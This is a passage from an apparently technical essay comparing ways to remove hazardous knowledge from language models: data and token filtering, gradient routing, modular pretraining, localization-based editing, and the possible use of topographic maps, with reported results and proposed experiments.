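The masked model resisted retraining as well as the strictly filtered model did, and it kept more knowledge of the neighbouring fields, though less than the weakly filtered model. Masking also wasted about 5% of the training compute. Shilov and colleagues note that their models were too small for tests of dangerous capabilities and that they measured prediction loss, which may not match what a model can do in practice.

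Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to models of up to 5 billion parameters. They add a small module for each sensitive field to the feed-forward layers, train it mainly on text from that field, and remove it for users who shouldn't have the capability. They trained an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They score the model on each field by the fraction of its full training that an ordinary model needed to reach the same loss. A score of 1 means no capability was lost, and lower is better for a field the model is meant to lose.

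When only half of the data was labeled, the modular model scored 0.60 on the removed fields and a model trained on filtered data scored 0.85. With complete labels, the modular models roughly matched the filtered ones, even as size increased, though the experimenters trained only one model of each kind at 2 and 5 billion parameters. Their retraining test was also fairly mild, using about half a million tokens.

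These methods directly address the first two conditions, since they concentrate a field's knowledge in one set of parameters and train the rest to work without it. They only partly solve the problem of neighbouring knowledge. Roland and colleagues warn that when a target capability overlaps heavily with a desired one, clean separation may be impossible with any method. Cloud and colleagues make the same point about bioweapons, since general biology includes much of the knowledge needed to build one.

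Roland and colleagues also mention an experiment that used something closer to a topographic penalty. In 2025, Golechha and colleagues rewarded a network for forming clusters of units that interact little with one another, without assigning a purpose to each cluster. The network developed smaller circuits, but its clusters didn't become more specialised in particular tasks. This evidence is indirect, because a clustering penalty isn't a smoothness penalty, but it suggests that structure alone doesn't sort knowledge into the categories an engineer cares about.

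### Leaving the knowledge out of training

Filtering training data does not require knowing where a network stores hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens after removing documents that contained terms linked to biological threats. Their stronger filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase. The filtered models showed no loss of ability outside biology and resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on about 305 million tokens of threat-related text. Earlier safeguards applied after training had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

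In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered single tokens instead of whole documents. (Rathi is also the first author of *TopoLM*.) They used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and biology as the neighbouring field to keep, so their study is a fairly direct test of whether the two can be separated. In their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, removing medical tokens left a model no better at medical text than an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. When they removed whole documents instead, the model matched an ordinary one trained with about 1/30 of the compute. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, did slightly worse on biology, and was unaffected on more distant subjects.

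Retraining the token-filtered model to full medical ability took 13 times as many tokens as retraining an RMU model. But filtering is sensitive to bad labels. Rathi and Radford could partly make up for a poor classifier by removing more text, some of it harmless, and using more training compute.

Filtering also leaves a model able to use hazardous facts supplied in its prompt, and deleting a patch probably would too. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models the relevant scientific abstract along with each question, the models answered well. Removing this ability would mean damaging the model's general understanding of biology, which the engineer wanted to keep.

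A topographic map would have to compete with these results. Filtering is the standard for durability, and routing is nearly as durable and still works when some labels are missing. A patch lesion's main attraction is that an engineer could perform it on a finished model, so it is most comparable to methods that edit a model after training.

### Whether knowing the location helps

Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that the layers where causal tracing located a fact were a poor guide to the layers where an edit worked best. Causal tracing finds the parts of a network that matter for a fact by corrupting the input and then restoring the activations of one part at a time.

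Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) confirm in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that editing the components identified by causal tracing and similar methods often works no better than changing the whole model. They attribute this to selecting components only by their effect on the output. Recalling that an athlete plays basketball seems to take at least two stages. Some feed-forward layers look up the sport and add it to the network's internal description of the athlete, and later components extract it and turn it into an answer. Output-based methods tend to find the extraction stage. An edit there can block the usual answer but leave the fact in the network, where a differently worded question can still retrieve it.

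To find the lookup stage in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, they trained simple classifiers to read an athlete's sport from the activations at each layer. They edited only the layers where the classifiers' accuracy rose fastest, changing as many parameters as they had for the output-based locations. They then retrained the model on half of the edited facts and tested it on the other half. If those facts came back too, the knowledge was still in the network. Edits to the lookup layers held up better than the alternatives, both under this retraining and when the questions were multiple-choice.

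This matters for topographic networks because scoring a patch lesion by its effect on accuracy is an output-based method. If silencing a patch stops a network from naming a virus, the patch may store the knowledge or may only help to express it. An engineer could use the same kind of classifier to test whether the activations after the lesion still contain the answer. But Guo and colleagues edited whole layers, so their success doesn't show that a patch within a layer would be a good target.

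Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engram*, locate knowledge in a different sense. They calculate which component of a layer's weights W deals with a target topic:

W⁺ = W Σ⁺(Σ⁺ + Σ⁻)†

Σ⁺ summarises the layer's inputs when the network processes the target, and Σ⁻ does the same for everything it should keep. The dagger marks a kind of matrix inverse. The method then subtracts W⁺, or a multiple of it, from the weights. In the simplest case, each direction of activity can be treated separately. If the target has a strength of 9 along some direction and everything else has a strength of 1, subtracting W⁺ removes 90% of the weight along it. If both have a strength of 5, it removes only half of the weight the target uses, and the other topics lose that same half. This is the same overlap problem as with the bell curves, but in activation space instead of on a map.

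The method worked well for removing one class from an image-recognition network. With its best setting it scored 0.984, compared with 0.956 for the next-best method and 0.999 for a network retrained without the class. On TOFU, with a language model of about a billion parameters, it left the least word-for-word memory of the forgotten authors (a score of 0.028, against at least 0.095 for the other methods in the main comparison). It did worse on privacy, scoring 0.645, compared with 0.955 for the best competitor and 1 for a model that had never seen the authors. Kwon and colleagues say it still trails the best iterative methods overall, though it takes about two minutes instead of tens of minutes. Their main results include no retraining test.

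In the language model, the component was strongest in the query and key matrices of the attention layers and the gate matrices of the feed-forward layers. Removing it from only these matrices worked as well as removing it everywhere. But the component is a set of directions in the weights of many layers, and one direction can involve every unit in a layer. Knowledge can therefore be localized well enough to edit even if it doesn't occupy a patch that could be cut out of a sheet.

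These studies suggest that location helps engineers remove knowledge if it identifies the stage that stores the knowledge, or if they trained the network to store the knowledge there. A topographic map alone meets neither condition, because it only shows which units respond alike, and units inside and outside the storage stage could respond to the same topic.

### What a topographic map could offer

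The best argument for topographic maps is that training them takes no labels. Gradient routing and filtering require a developer to decide in advance what is hazardous. If a new danger becomes known after training, the developer has to train again to filter or route the text. With a map, the developer could write a localizer for the new topic and look for a region. The localizer still needs labelled examples, but hundreds might be enough, whereas a filter has to classify billions of tokens.

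This advantage is smaller than it sounds, because a localizer and the method of Kwon and colleagues also work on networks without a map. Routing can also work with labels as rough as the list of 20 virology tokens.

A map would also let the engineer test, before deleting a patch, what its units and their neighbours respond to, and see whether vaccine research lies at the edge of the cut or in the middle of it. If vaccine research were far from the hazardous knowledge, the deletion would do it little damage. If the two overlapped, the engineer would know to use another method. A map could help in this way even if it were useless for deleting patches, provided that what units respond to is a fair guide to what they do, but the evidence for that is mixed.

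A developer could combine a smoothness penalty with routing by reserving one corner of each sheet for labelled hazardous text and letting the penalty organise the rest. Knowledge learned from unlabelled text about the same hazard might then be drawn towards that corner, both by absorption and because the penalty favours placing similar units next to each other. The developer could also see on the sheet how far related knowledge extends beyond the corner, and choose a narrow or wide cut accordingly.

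The two methods could also interfere with each other. The penalty pushes units just outside the corner to respond like those just inside it, which would copy hazardous knowledge across the border that routing is meant to enforce. The developer could avoid this by leaving pairs that straddle the border out of the penalty, but the map would then be less continuous. A simple test of whether the combination is worthwhile would be to train some models with routing alone and others with both methods, label half of the hazardous text, and compare how much hazardous and neighbouring knowledge each model has left after deletion and retraining.

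No published study appears to have tried to remove hazardous knowledge by cutting out a patch, or to have tested any topographic model on TOFU, WMDP or another unlearning benchmark. Ranka and colleagues list a language-model version of their experiments as future work. Model size is one obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues needed 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens to reach 50% on WMDP's biology questions, and Rathi and Radford found that models below 1.8 billion parameters were too weak for their medical questions to be informative. TopoLM is much smaller than that, so it would probably score near chance on WMDP even before lesioning.

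An experimenter could still test TopoLM much as Rathi and Radford tested their smaller models, by measuring prediction loss on medical, biological and unrelated text. The experimenter would delete the most medicine-selective patches, record the three losses, and then retrain the model on a few medical articles. The twin would lose an equal number of its most medicine-selective units and go through the same retraining. TOFU could also be used, because the experimenter first teaches the model about the invented authors. However, the model would learn those facts through brief fine-tuning after its map had formed, so the result might reveal little about where a network keeps what it learned in its main training.
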